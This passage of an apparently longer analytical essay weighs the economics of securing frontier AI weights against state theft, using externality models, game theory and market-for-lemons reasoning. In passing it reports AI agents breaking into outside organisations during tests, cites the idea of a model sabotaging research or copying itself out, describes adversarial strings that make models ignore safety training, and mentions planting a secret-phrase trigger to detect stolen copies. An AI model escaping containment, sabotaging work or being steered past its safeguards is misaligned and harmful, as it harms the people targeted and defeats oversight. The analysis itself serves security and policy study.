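That assumes the developer pays once, but slower research and restricted access to the newest models are costs that continue for as long as the strict rules do. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of a company's total budget. If the budget in this example were about equal to sales, SL5 would cost $1.3 billion a month, for an expected saving of $120 million. On those figures, it would not pay for itself even if the thief took all of the developer's customers.

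## The case that most harm from theft falls on outsiders

A developer that declines to pay for SL5 because it would never recover the cost may have calculated correctly, but its calculation leaves out the harm a theft does to everyone else (*E*). If *E* is much larger than the developer's own loss (*L*), the developer can manage its money sensibly and still leave far too much risk with people who have no say in its security budget.

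### What outsiders stand to lose

Misuse is the most direct harm, since a thief can remove a model's safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push companies to deploy models safely. Dave Banerjee's forum post *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development among the possible uses of stolen weights.

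A rival state could also gain a military or intelligence advantage. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a successful thief could erase "potentially years of technological advantage" and worsen the race between countries. That seems too high given Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months. A gain of years is plausible mainly if the thief takes an unreleased model and uses it to speed up its own research.

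The thief might then develop the model further without the original developer's tests or monitoring. A government that has just caught up has a reason to hurry, and so does one that has just lost its lead. If a more capable successor caused an accident, the victims could be in any country, including the thief's own.

Nobody has publicly traced any of these harms to a theft of frontier weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, so they evidently don't count the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models as thefts. They do report that criminals use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, and that groups associated with states use it in cyberattacks, but as far as anyone knows, neither needed stolen weights to do so.

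Hackers have also stolen secrets from OpenAI, a frontier developer. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), they got into an internal forum and took details of how the company's technology was designed, though probably no algorithms or training data. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public. The theft is not known to have harmed outsiders.

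The case for a large *E* therefore combines two things that have so far happened separately, the misuse of AI and the theft of a developer's secrets. The worst possibilities are still projections. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Failing to rule this out is much weaker evidence than showing that anyone would succeed.

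### Cash machines and computer viruses

The economic problem is older than frontier AI. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. In one of his examples, British banks grew careless about cash-machine fraud because customers who disputed a withdrawal had to prove the bank wrong, whereas in America the burden of proof was on the bank. British banks suffered more fraud than American banks despite spending more on security.

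Anderson also cited the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might pay $100 for software that protects their own computer from viruses, but are unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers from using that computer against someone else. Anderson and Tyler Moore's 2006 review in *Science*, *The Economics of Information Security*, brought this kind of work to a wider scientific audience.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers later took up this idea in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), which describes cyber theft as a source of externalities, or costs that fall on outsiders, and concludes that they may lead companies to rationally underinvest. On this account, a company could underinvest even if its staff were diligent and understood security.

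An AI developer has some reason to care about harm to its customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. Accidents such as toxic output or bad legal advice hurt those firms, so the company can charge them more for a safer model. It may still invest too little in safety, because the higher fees bring it only part of the benefit. The paper does not model catastrophic risks or theft. The incentive to prevent theft is probably weaker, because the victims of a cyberattack that uses stolen weights may never have been customers, in which case the developer cannot charge them more for better security.

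### The Gordon-Loeb model

The standard way to calculate how much a firm should spend on security comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Let *z* be the firm's extra spending and *S*(*z*) the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending. With no extra spending the probability is *v*. If an attack is certain to come, the firm's net benefit is

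[*v* − *S*(*z*)] × *L* − *z*.

The first part is the reduction in expected loss, and the second is its cost. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the probability by less than the one before. The firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar, which gives the first-order condition

−*S*′(*z*) × *L* = 1,

where *S*′(*z*) is the slope of *S* at *z*.

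To see what this implies, take one of the curves that Gordon and Loeb studied, with invented numbers and *z* in millions of dollars:

*S*(*z*) = 0.2 / (0.1*z* + 1).

With no spending, a theft succeeds 20 percent of the time. The first $10 million halves that to 10 percent, and it takes another $20 million to halve it again. The first-order condition becomes 0.02 × *L* = (0.1*z* + 1)², so the best spending is

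*z* = 10 × (√(0.02*L*) − 1).

In the earlier example, where the stolen model has five months of commercial life left and the private loss is $2 billion, this comes to about $53 million. The chance of theft falls to 3.2 percent.

Suppose the theft would also do $20 billion of external harm, another invented figure. Replacing *L* with *L* + *E* raises the best spending to about $200 million and lowers the chance of theft to just under 1 percent. The extra $147 million would cut outsiders' expected losses by about $440 million but the developer's by only $44 million, so a developer that counts only its own losses stops at $53 million.

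Including the harm to outsiders makes the total loss eleven times as large, but the right budget less than four times as large. The $53 million the developer would spend in its own interest achieves almost nine-tenths of the worthwhile reduction in risk. If security against states worked like this, developers would underinvest, but self-interest would still lead them to achieve most of that reduction.

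### The 37 percent rule and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb are best known for showing that, for the two families of curves they examined, a firm should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of the loss it would expect without the spending. In the example, the developer's expected loss is 20 percent of $2 billion, or $400 million, and $53 million is 13 percent of that.

They left open whether the ceiling held more widely. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the mathematicians Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently proved that it holds for every log-convex curve. A curve is log-convex if each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the dollar before it.

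The ceiling can be derived in a few steps. Let *r* be the proportion of the remaining risk that the last dollar removes at the best level of spending, *z*\*. Earlier dollars removed at least that proportion, so

*S*(*z*\*) ≤ *v* × *e*^(−*rz*\*).

The last dollar also saves exactly one dollar, so *r* × *S*(*z*\*) × *L* = 1. Multiplying both sides by *z*\* and using the inequality gives

*z*\* ≤ *rz*\* × *e*^(−*rz*\*) × *vL*.

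The expression *rz*\* × *e*^(−*rz*\*) is at most 1/*e* for any value of *rz*\*, so the best amount to spend is at most 1/*e* of the expected loss, *vL*.

In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended the model to external harm by counting outsiders' losses along with the firm's own. This raises the ceiling by 37 percent of the expected external harm, from about $147 million to $1.6 billion in the example. The best spending level on that curve is still $200 million, so the higher ceiling doesn't mean that $1.6 billion would be well spent.

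The ceiling does not hold for every curve. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases in which a large enough sum removes the risk completely or almost completely. Some of these cases meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and justify spending close to 50 percent of the expected loss. When Willemson dropped one technical condition about the smoothness of the curve, the figure came close to 100 percent. In the extreme case, the risk falls to zero in almost a straight line, so the last dollar reduces it nearly as much as the first and the firm should keep spending until the risk is gone.

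Gordon and Loeb also acknowledge that their result assumes new security spending has no fixed costs, and that their model isn't meant for national assets or catastrophic losses, which make up much of what people fear from stolen weights. They expected a decision-maker facing losses that large to be risk-averse and so to spend more than the model recommends.

They also show that, on some curves, a very exposed target is so expensive to protect that the firm should spend nothing. In one of their numerical examples, this happens once the chance of a successful attack exceeds about 70 percent. A developer that expects a leading state to succeed almost every time could reason the same way. But if the total loss were eleven times the private loss, as it is above, the cutoff for society would be about 98 percent. Between those two figures, the developer would spend nothing even though some spending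 would be worthwhile for society.

### State-proof security as one large step

Suppose now that the developer can't buy security a little at a time. A single programme would cut the chance of theft from 20 to 2 percent, and half the programme would achieve nothing. A theft would cost the developer $2 billion, so the 18-point reduction is worth $360 million to it. Outsiders would lose another $20 billion, so the reduction is worth $3.96 billion to society as a whole. If the programme costs $1 billion, the developer won't buy it, even though buying it would leave society $2.96 billion better off.

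Here the developer does nothing, and the chance of theft stays at 20 percent. This is a much worse failure than on the smooth curve, where the developer stopped early but had already removed most of the risk.

Protection against a leading state is probably closer to this case, because such a state can try many methods at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it has four independent routes to the weights, through software, staff, suppliers and buildings. Each route works 90 percent of the time against ordinary defences and 5 percent against SL5 defences. If the state tries all four, securing three lowers the chance of theft only from nearly 100 percent to 91 percent. Securing the fourth lowers it to 19 percent, so the developer gets most of the benefit only after paying to secure every route.

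SL5 takes years of preparation, which has a similar effect. Gordon and Loeb defend their smooth curves partly by arguing that a firm can often spread a large commitment over many small payments. A developer can spread out the payments for an isolated network, but the network protects very little until it is finished and the developer has moved its work onto it.

The comparison with a single step still overstates the problem, because measures on the way to SL5 also hinder criminals, and one programme can protect several models. If one payment of $1 billion protected three successive models, each with the same risk and the same private loss, the programme would be worth $1.08 billion to the developer, just enough to justify buying it. Running costs would quickly use up the $80 million margin.

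### How large the harm would have to be

One objection is that nobody has measured *E* and the $20 billion is made up. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that AI, unlike nuclear energy or electric power, has little precedent for a private company's security lapse seriously harming society. They add that policy may therefore depend on perceptions of the risk, which differ enormously. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears of societal threats from advanced AI "preposterously ridiculous". Farrow and Szanton's *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (2016) used legal cases to estimate roughly how large external effects are in ordinary cybersecurity and how far the law makes firms bear them. No theft of frontier weights had been confirmed by the end of 2025, so there was no comparable set of cases for AI.

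But a decision about security doesn't require an exact figure. The $1 billion programme is worth buying if a theft would do more than about $5.6 billion of harm in total, which means more than $3.6 billion to outsiders. Someone who is unsure whether the external harm would be $10 billion or $200 billion can still conclude that the programme is worthwhile.

This answer is much less convincing if SL5 is as expensive as Ladish guessed. The developer in the previous section takes in and spends about $4 billion a month, so a third of its budget is $16 billion a year. If the programme lowers the chance of a theft in any year by 18 percentage points, it is worth buying only if a theft would do at least about $89 billion of harm. That isn't an absurd figure for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, but any estimate of that harm depends almost entirely on a guess about a rare event. Someone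 who thinks a theft has a 1 percent chance of leading to a $1 trillion disaster would add $10 billion to *E*, while someone who puts the chance at 0.01 percent would add only $100 million.

Some of the losses are gains to someone else. Customers who switch to a cheap stolen copy save some of the money the developer loses, and people in the thief's country may benefit from the model. A calculation that counted everyone equally would subtract those gains from the harm, but an American official deciding whether to regulate security would probably not subtract the gains to a rival state.

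### What a state gains from one model

Banerjee, who describes his post as hastily written, gives several reasons to think that stolen weights are worth less than people assume. He points out that open-weight models trail the frontier by only a short time, that the weights reveal little about how the developer trained the model, and that a state such as Russia lacks the chips to sell access more cheaply than OpenAI does. Publishing the weights or selling access would also harm the state's diplomatic relations, because the developer could prove the theft. For instance, it could train the model to react to a secret phrase and then try the phrase on the suspected copy.

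These are good reasons to doubt that a state would make much money from a stolen model, but they apply less to misuse, since a state doesn't need customers to use a model for surveillance or hacking. Banerjee makes an exception for unreleased models that speed up AI research, which he thinks could help a lagging country overtake the leader. He also thinks an attacker able to take the weights has probably taken many of the training secrets too, so a theft could be worth more than the weights alone.

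A state that expected to gain little from stealing a model would have no reason to put 1,000 people and $1 billion into the theft, and the developer would not need SL5 to keep it out. So anyone who thinks a top-priority operation is likely must believe that the state expects a large benefit. The state can be wrong about that, and its benefit isn't the same as the harm to outsiders. But where the benefit is a military or intelligence advantage over other countries, a larger benefit to the state probably means more harm to outsiders.

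### Founders who fear catastrophe

The calculations also assume that a developer cares only about its own losses. Some founders of AI companies have publicly warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they may count harm to outsiders when they set a security budget. A little altruism would change the result. In the $1 billion example, a founder who counted each dollar of outsiders' losses as 18 cents of the company's own would buy the programme.

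The founder would have to give outsiders' losses more weight if a thief could go elsewhere. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a state kept out of one company would steal a similar model from another. That halves the benefit to outsiders, so the founder would have to value each dollar of their losses at 36 cents to justify the spending. If SL5 costs $16 billion a year and the external harm is still $20 billion, even a founder who valued outsiders' losses as highly as the company's own would not buy it.

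No developer is known to have reached SL5, but that doesn't show how much founders care about outsiders. They may care little, or they may think SL5 costs too much, won't work or can't be built yet. A founder who believes rivals are less careful might also sincerely conclude that spending the money on staying ahead does outsiders more good.

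## The case that competition penalises secure developers

A developer might be willing to pay for security that can withstand state attackers if its rivals paid for it too. If it tightens security alone, its research slows down while theirs doesn't, and it may lose customers and staff to them. Every developer could then prefer a secure industry and still refuse to go first. The strength of this argument depends on how much strict security slows a company down and how much business the company loses as a result.

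### Research on an isolated network

Under the draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues, researchers would do many ordinary tasks differently. New outside data would stay in a separate staging area until software and a human reviewer had checked it for content planted to corrupt a model. Any job that directly accesses the protected weights, including further training and research into the model's internal mechanisms, would have to run inside a weight enclave. Two people would have to approve critical operations. The draft also suggests, speculatively, that sites training a model together exchange their updates once a day on physical media.

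Waiting for approval slows short experiments proportionally more than long ones. A researcher whose experiment runs for a day, and who waits another day for approval, gets half as many results. If the experiment runs for a month, the same wait reduces the number of results by about 3 percent.

Protecting research ideas would disrupt work more than protecting weights, because ideas are in documents, conversations and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of security for ideas. At the third, staff can't use their own devices for AI research or plug in removable drives, and software monitors for unusual behaviour. At the fourth, the company restricts foreign travel, makes staff report relationships, reviews what they publish or post, and screens them as they leave secure rooms. It also bans AI coding assistants that run outside its own systems. At the fifth, nobody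 works remotely on the protected ideas or belongs to more than one of the most sensitive research groups, and the company may need living quarters on site. The company makes no exceptions to these rules, even when systems are down.

A company that only wants to protect its weights can avoid much of this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level four and its ideas at level two. The draft SL5 standard, however, also covers research that would help a state build a comparable model.

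Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts for a workshop in May 2025, and the experts disagreed sharply about security measures that would hurt productivity and culture. Both sides generally accepted that the measures were disruptive and that they were necessary to stop a state, but they disagreed about whether a given company's secrets were worth the disruption. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted the value of soundproofing and shielded rooms, while people with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought them essential.

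Only one of the 20 had expertise in AI research. The group was therefore better qualified to judge what spies can do than how much output a research team would lose, and the size of the slowdown is still a matter of opinion.

### Vetting, hiring and openness

The draft SL5 standard has five vetting grades. For the top two, the company interviews the candidate and people who know them, and verifies what they say. Staff with sensitive access accept closer monitoring and some restrictions that continue after they leave. A researcher with several job offers may prefer a company that asks for none of this.

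Companies also can't vet candidates as thoroughly as a government can. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish points out that hiring laws limit what companies can screen for, which is one reason he wants the government's help.

Foreign nationals are a particular difficulty, because a state can put pressure on relatives at home and an American employer may be unable to check foreign records. American security clearances are normally open only to citizens. But US law generally forbids employers to turn away permanent residents or refugees for not being citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A developer that voluntarily adopted the government's citizens-only rule could break the law, and would also lose many of the researchers it competes for. But SL5 doesn't necessarily require all staff to be citizens. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues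 would accept equivalent vetting in place of a clearance, and Thiergart and colleagues intend their grades as a private substitute.

Secrecy also conflicts with many AI researchers' preference for discussing ideas freely and publishing some of them. Ladish contrasts AI companies with the Manhattan Project, which was set up from the start to keep its work from other states. A company that tries to change its culture later has to persuade people who joined under looser rules to accept the change.

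*Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that security proposals will achieve nothing if they ignore the burden on the people subject to them. It suggests surveying staff first and applying stronger controls to the riskiest internal models before extending them to the whole company. That would limit the disruption and give the company some evidence of how burdensome the controls are. But the riskiest models include some of the ones that researchers most want to use.

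### The effect on safety research

Safety researchers also have reason to worry about strict security, because they spend much of their time probing the most capable models. They need to run many short experiments, such as trying a new kind of safety training and then looking for ways around it, and delays hurt these most. Research into a model's internal mechanisms is especially hard under strict security, because the results may contain information about the weights and so be subject to limits on outgoing data. A founder who wants strong security to protect outsiders could therefore slow research that protects them from the model itself.

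However, some measures protect against both dangers. The draft SL5 standard treats a model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat, and Thiergart and colleagues say that the defences against it overlap substantially with those against states. A limit on outgoing data, for instance, works whether a spy or a model is trying to send out the weights. Background checks on staff don't restrain a model, so the conflict remains there. A company can reduce the conflict by giving safety researchers priority for the access it allows, though other teams would then wait longer.

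Whether the delay is worth accepting also depends on what a thief would do with the model. If the thief would do no safety research, it may still be safer for a developer to be secure but slower.

### A prisoner's dilemma between two developers

Game theory makes the race argument more precise. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to adopt strict security. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's, in invented units.

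| | B is secure | B is not secure |
|---|---|---|
| **A is secure** | 8, 8 | 1, 9 |
| **A is not secure** | 9, 1 | 6, 6 |

These numbers follow from a few assumptions. Each developer starts with 6, and security costs 2. If both are secure, each gains 4 because the state can't steal their models, and ends up with 6 − 2 + 4 = 8. If only one is secure, the state steals the other's model and neither gains the 4. The secure developer is also slower, so it loses business worth 3 to its rival. It ends up with 6 − 2 − 3 = 1, and the rival with 6 + 3 = 9.

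A does better without security whatever B does. If B is secure, A gets 9 without security and 8 with it. If B isn't secure, A gets 6 without security and 1 with it. B faces the same payoffs, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both go without security and get 6, although each would get 8 if both were secure.

A promise to be secure doesn't help, since each developer gains by breaking it. Rivals who compete repeatedly can sometimes cooperate by threatening to retaliate, but only if they can tell when the other side cheats. A developer can easily see that a rival has released a new model, but not that the rival has stopped vetting its engineers properly.

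A penalty for staying insecure could change the result. If the penalty were more than 1 when the rival is secure, neither developer would gain by abandoning an arrangement in which both are secure. If it were always more than 5, being secure would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

Mitch and colleagues make a similar argument without the numbers. They think developers may be discouraged from investing in security if they believe their peers aren't doing so, and cite Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Ladish calls the situation a "tragedy of the commons". Some developers allow for this in their safety frameworks, with clauses that take account of what competitors do.

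### If delay cost no business

The result changes if a secure developer loses no market share to its rival. Security still costs 2, and the benefit of 4 still depends on both developers being secure.

| | B is secure | B is not secure |
|---|---|---|
| **A is secure** | 8, 8 | 4, 6 |
| **A is not secure** | 6, 4 | 6, 6 |

If A expects B to be secure, it now does better by being secure too, with a payoff of 8 instead of 6. If it expects B to be insecure, it does better by saving its money, with a payoff of 6 instead of 4. The developers could end up both secure or both insecure, and in either case neither would want to change alone. They can solve this coordination problem if each has good reason to trust the other.

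How much trust they need is easy to calculate. If A thinks B will be secure with probability *p*, it should choose security when

8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) > 6,

which means when *p* is above 50 percent. More generally, if a developer that is secure alone loses business worth *m* to its rival, *p* has to be above (2 + *m*)/4. When *m* is 1, A needs to be more than 75 percent confident. Once *m* reaches 2, even certainty is no longer enough to make security the better choice, and above 2 the prisoner's dilemma returns.

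So people who disagree about the race may really disagree about the size of *m*. It could be small if customers are tied to long contracts or the delay is only a few weeks, but large if a few weeks decide who releases the best model. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company that is close to fully automating its AI research and would get more value from that research than from customers. An isolated network might suit such a company better than it would suit one that sells access over the internet. But if the company's models were improving themselves quickly, a short delay could also hurt it far more than a few lost sales would.

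Where *m* is small, credible checks of each developer's security could be enough. The checks would have to cover the security itself, because a public promise is easy to make. A common standard would also help, since developers need to agree on what to check. Mitch and colleagues suggest that a standard drawn up by consensus could make companies less reluctant to act.

Any reassurance American developers give one another doesn't cover foreign competitors. Mitch and colleagues note that strict requirements could slow American companies and help competitors in countries such as China, which may not impose similar rules. A Chinese developer that has to do its own research gains from an American slowdown, but one that receives stolen American weights may lose more from better American security than it gains from the slowdown.

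### One lax developer

Both tables assume that a state can steal what it wants from whichever developer is the easier target. Hal Varian analysed this kind of situation in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). When a shared defence is only as good as its weakest part, nobody gains by doing more than the participant who does least. The level of protection therefore depends on the participant with the least to gain relative to its costs, even if everyone else would pay for more.

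The coordination problem depends entirely on this weakest-link assumption. If a developer's security brought it the full benefit of 4 whatever its rival did, and it lost no market share, it would get 8 by being secure and 6 by not, so it would need no assurance from anyone. But if being secure alone lost it 3 in market share, it would get 5, less than the 6 it would get without security, so the prisoner's dilemma doesn't depend on the assumption.

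A state can also try to steal from every developer, and then the other developers' spending on security still helps somewhat. Suppose three developers have equally good models, and an attempt on any one of them succeeds 60 percent of the time against ordinary security and 10 percent against strict security.

| Developers with strict security | Chance that the state gets at least one model |
|---|---|
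| None of three | 94% |
| One of three | 86% |
| Two of three | 68% |
| All three | 27% |

The first developer to become secure lowers the state's chance of success by 8 percentage points, the second by 18 and the third by about 40. The first therefore pays the full cost of security for the smallest improvement, and most of the possible reduction is lost if the last developer stays insecure.

The number of developers matters too. If six developers were all secure, the state would still get at least one model 47 percent of the time. Ladish gives this as a reason to concentrate frontier AI in fewer places. He expects some companies to remain relatively weak even if the government tells them all to reach SL5, and suggests that the government might secure the computing facilities itself.

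The calculation treats the three models as interchangeable and the attempts as independent. If the lax developer is six months behind, a state that steals its model is also six months behind, and the leader's security has still protected its advantage. But if all the developers rely on the same vulnerable software, an attacker who finds one flaw could breach them all. The weakest-link argument is therefore strongest when several companies are close to the frontier, which is also when competition between them is likely to be most intense.

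### Accounts from former employees

The best-known complaint from inside a developer is Leopold Aschenbrenner's. He was a researcher on OpenAI's team for controlling future, more capable models until the company dismissed him in April 2024. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had written an internal memo warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign states from stealing its most important secrets. He shared the memo with board members after a serious security incident.

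According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI's human resources department then gave him a warning and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. OpenAI later dismissed him over a document he had sent to outside researchers for comment. He said that he had removed the sensitive parts first and that such sharing was normal. He also said the company told him that the security memo was a major reason it dismissed him instead of warning him again.

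OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. It also said it had dealt with the incident he mentioned, and told the board about it, before he joined. Outsiders can't tell from these statements why OpenAI dismissed him. Even if his account is entirely accurate, an organisation can react badly to criticism for reasons unrelated to its competitors.

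Other testimony connects weak security with the race more directly. According to Mitch and colleagues, former employees of frontier developers have described a lax approach to safety and security and attributed it to a wish not to slow progress. Mitch and colleagues take this from an article in Time, not from their own 17 interviews. Former employees may also be unusually critical of the companies they left. Still, they describe what the race argument predicts, and outsiders would have trouble observing it.

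### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, two leading developers accepted delays for the sake of security, which a simple version of the race argument would not have predicted.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach a "critical" level of capability. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

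In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It then moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

The timing suggests that both companies were responding mainly to their own models. Anthropic also had more ordinary lapses to deal with. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in March a misconfigured website system revealed information about Mythos Preview, and that later that month the company accidentally published the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code. Neither lapse involved a foreign intelligence service. Customers also notice reliability and privacy, so moving engineers to work on them may have been partly a commercial decision.

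These steps may have made theft harder anyway, because stricter isolation of test systems and tighter limits on outgoing connections would obstruct a spy as well as an AI agent. But an escaped agent gives a company much less reason to build shielded rooms, investigate its suppliers or vet its staff more thoroughly, and a leading state could exploit any of those gaps.

The pauses had no obvious effect on OpenAI's market position. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, and four days later the model shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on an index of AI ability published by the research company Artificial Analysis. That is weak evidence that security does little competitive harm, because nobody knows how much further ahead OpenAI would have been without the delay. Anthropic's sacrifice is even harder to see, because it consists largely of features that 150 engineers would otherwise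 have built.

A pause of a few weeks is also much less demanding than SL5, whose restrictions would continue for years. Anthropic was diverting engineers and pausing some training at about the same time as OpenAI, so each had less reason to fear that its rival would pull ahead. The incidents were public and embarrassing enough to push both companies to respond without a formal agreement. A successful theft by a state would probably stay secret, so it wouldn't create that pressure.

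## The case that buyers neither demand nor can judge security

A developer that slowed its research to improve security could make up some of the loss if customers paid more for well-protected models. Customers might refuse because they don't mind a state stealing the weights, or because they do mind but can't tell a secure developer from an insecure one. Better security certificates would help only with the second problem.

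### What a business customer wants

An insurance company that buys access to an AI model wants its records to stay private and the service to keep running. If a foreign intelligence agency copies the model's weights, the service keeps running, and the insurer's records may stay private. The insurer could even gain if the stolen copy later reached the market and pushed prices down.

Suppose a developer has 50,000 business customers who know everything about its security, and a theft would cost each of them $10,000, mostly in extra precautions. Lowering the chance of theft by 30 percentage points is then worth $3,000 to each customer, or $150 million in total. That would cover only 1.5 percent of the hypothetical $10 billion improvement used earlier, so even these fully informed customers wouldn't pay for it.

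Developers do think some kinds of safety sell. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) cites an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. A customer notices in its own work when it can't control a model, but it may never learn that someone has copied the model's weights.

The popularity of open-weight models is better evidence of what customers want, because anyone can download those weights. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy. A company that worries about its data may even prefer a model with unprotected weights, because it can run the model on its own computers and send nothing to the developer.

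The committee compares this with the spread of Chinese telecoms equipment. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE was a direct threat to American networks, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The warning was public, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the carriers' choice. The equipment saved them money, and much of the danger was to the country rather than to them.

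Customers do have some stake in keeping the weights secure. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to compute strings of text that make a model ignore its safety training. Someone with stolen weights could look for such strings in private and then use them against a company whose AI agents run on the same model. The strings Zou and colleagues found also worked on some models whose weights they didn't have, so theft makes this attack easier but isn't necessary for it. Companies may care more about theft as they give agents more access to their systems.

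Customers who care only about their own data still pay for some protection of the model weights, because an intruder in the developer's network may be able to reach both. But a developer can protect customer data by encrypting each customer's records or deleting them quickly, without moving its research to an isolated network.

There is no well-known case of a commercial customer paying more, or awarding a contract, because a developer protects its weights better than its rivals do. Such cases may exist, since large contracts are usually confidential. But if they were common, developers would have good reason to advertise them.

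### A market for lemons

Some customers may still care about theft, for reasons of patriotism, reputation or their own exposure to an attack, but they then have to work out which developers are secure. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains what can happen when buyers can't judge quality. The seller of a used car knows whether it is a lemon (American slang for a bad car) and the buyer doesn't, so buyers will pay only for average quality. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars for sale falls.

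The same thing can happen with AI contracts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that providing a year's access costs a secure developer $105,000 and an insecure one $70,000. Customers who care about security value the secure service at $120,000 and the insecure one at $80,000. If they could tell the two apart, they would pay the secure developer between $105,000 and $120,000.

Suppose customers value a contract with a secure developer at $120,000 and one with an insecure developer at $80,000. If they can't tell which developers are secure, and half are, a contract is worth $100,000 to them on average. A secure developer loses $5,000 on every contract at that price, so it cuts its security or leaves the market. Customers then learn to expect insecure developers and pay no more than $80,000. Nobody supplies the extra security, although it would cost $35,000 and customers would value it at $40,000.

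The market survives if customers are optimistic enough. When they believe a share *q* of developers is secure, they will pay up to 80,000 + 40,000*q* dollars, which covers the secure developer's costs once *q* reaches 62.5 percent. But unlike a used car's quality, which is mostly fixed by the time of sale, a developer's security depends on choices it makes every day. Any developer could quietly drop the extra measures, save $35,000 a contract and still charge the same price, so the customers' optimism would soon be wrong.

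Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* uses the lemons model to explain why bad security products sell as well as good ones. Buyers of those products at least want protection for themselves, whereas an AI customer is buying a model and never uses or sees the security of the developer's research network.

Akerlof described several ways in which markets cope when buyers can't judge quality, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A developer could guarantee its security by promising to pay customers if anyone stole its weights, a promise that would cost a secure company much less than an insecure one. However, the developer would usually be the first to learn of a theft and would have a strong incentive to hide it. Brand names have the same weakness, because a theft that buyers never hear about doesn't damage the developer's reputation.

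A brand also protects a developer less when the public doesn't distinguish between companies. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning from Anthropic that a serious safety incident involving "any frontier AI" could damage the reputation of the whole industry. If a theft had the same effect, a careful developer would suffer for a careless rival's breach and get only part of the benefit of its own care. The remaining remedy is licensing, or more broadly the judgement of an outside expert.

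### When the seller doesn't know either

In the lemons model, the seller knows the quality of what it sells. In *The Market for Silver Bullets* (2008), the financial cryptographer Ian Grigg argues that a seller of security often can't tell whether its product will stop a real attacker, because tests imitate attackers and real ones adapt to whatever they find. He calls a product that neither buyer nor seller can judge a "silver bullet".

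Grigg thinks that buyers and sellers in such a market imitate each other and settle on a set of "best practices". Following these becomes the safe choice for the person responsible, whether or not the practices work. After a breach, a security chief who followed them can say that anyone would have done the same, while one who spent the money on something unusual has to explain why. Nobody wants to deviate alone, so the practices can last even if they are wasteful.

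His argument fits state-proof security well. RAND's experts couldn't agree on whether any system would seriously hinder a top-priority operation, and a developer that has never noticed such an operation doesn't know whether it has faced one. For weaker security, he probably overstates how little sellers know. A developer knows whether its most sensitive systems connect to the internet, how many employees can copy the weights, and whether anyone checks their backgrounds. Making developers reveal these facts would help customers tell SL2 from SL3, but it wouldn't show whether a design for SL5 works. That requires testing the design with realistic attacks by people whose skills are close to a state's.

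### SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates

Business customers mostly rely on two kinds of audit, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. OpenAI and Anthropic advertise both on their trust pages, where they describe their own security.

A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. For a Type 1 report, the firm judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. The company itself describes the system and chooses the controls it says meet the criteria. It normally shows the full report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

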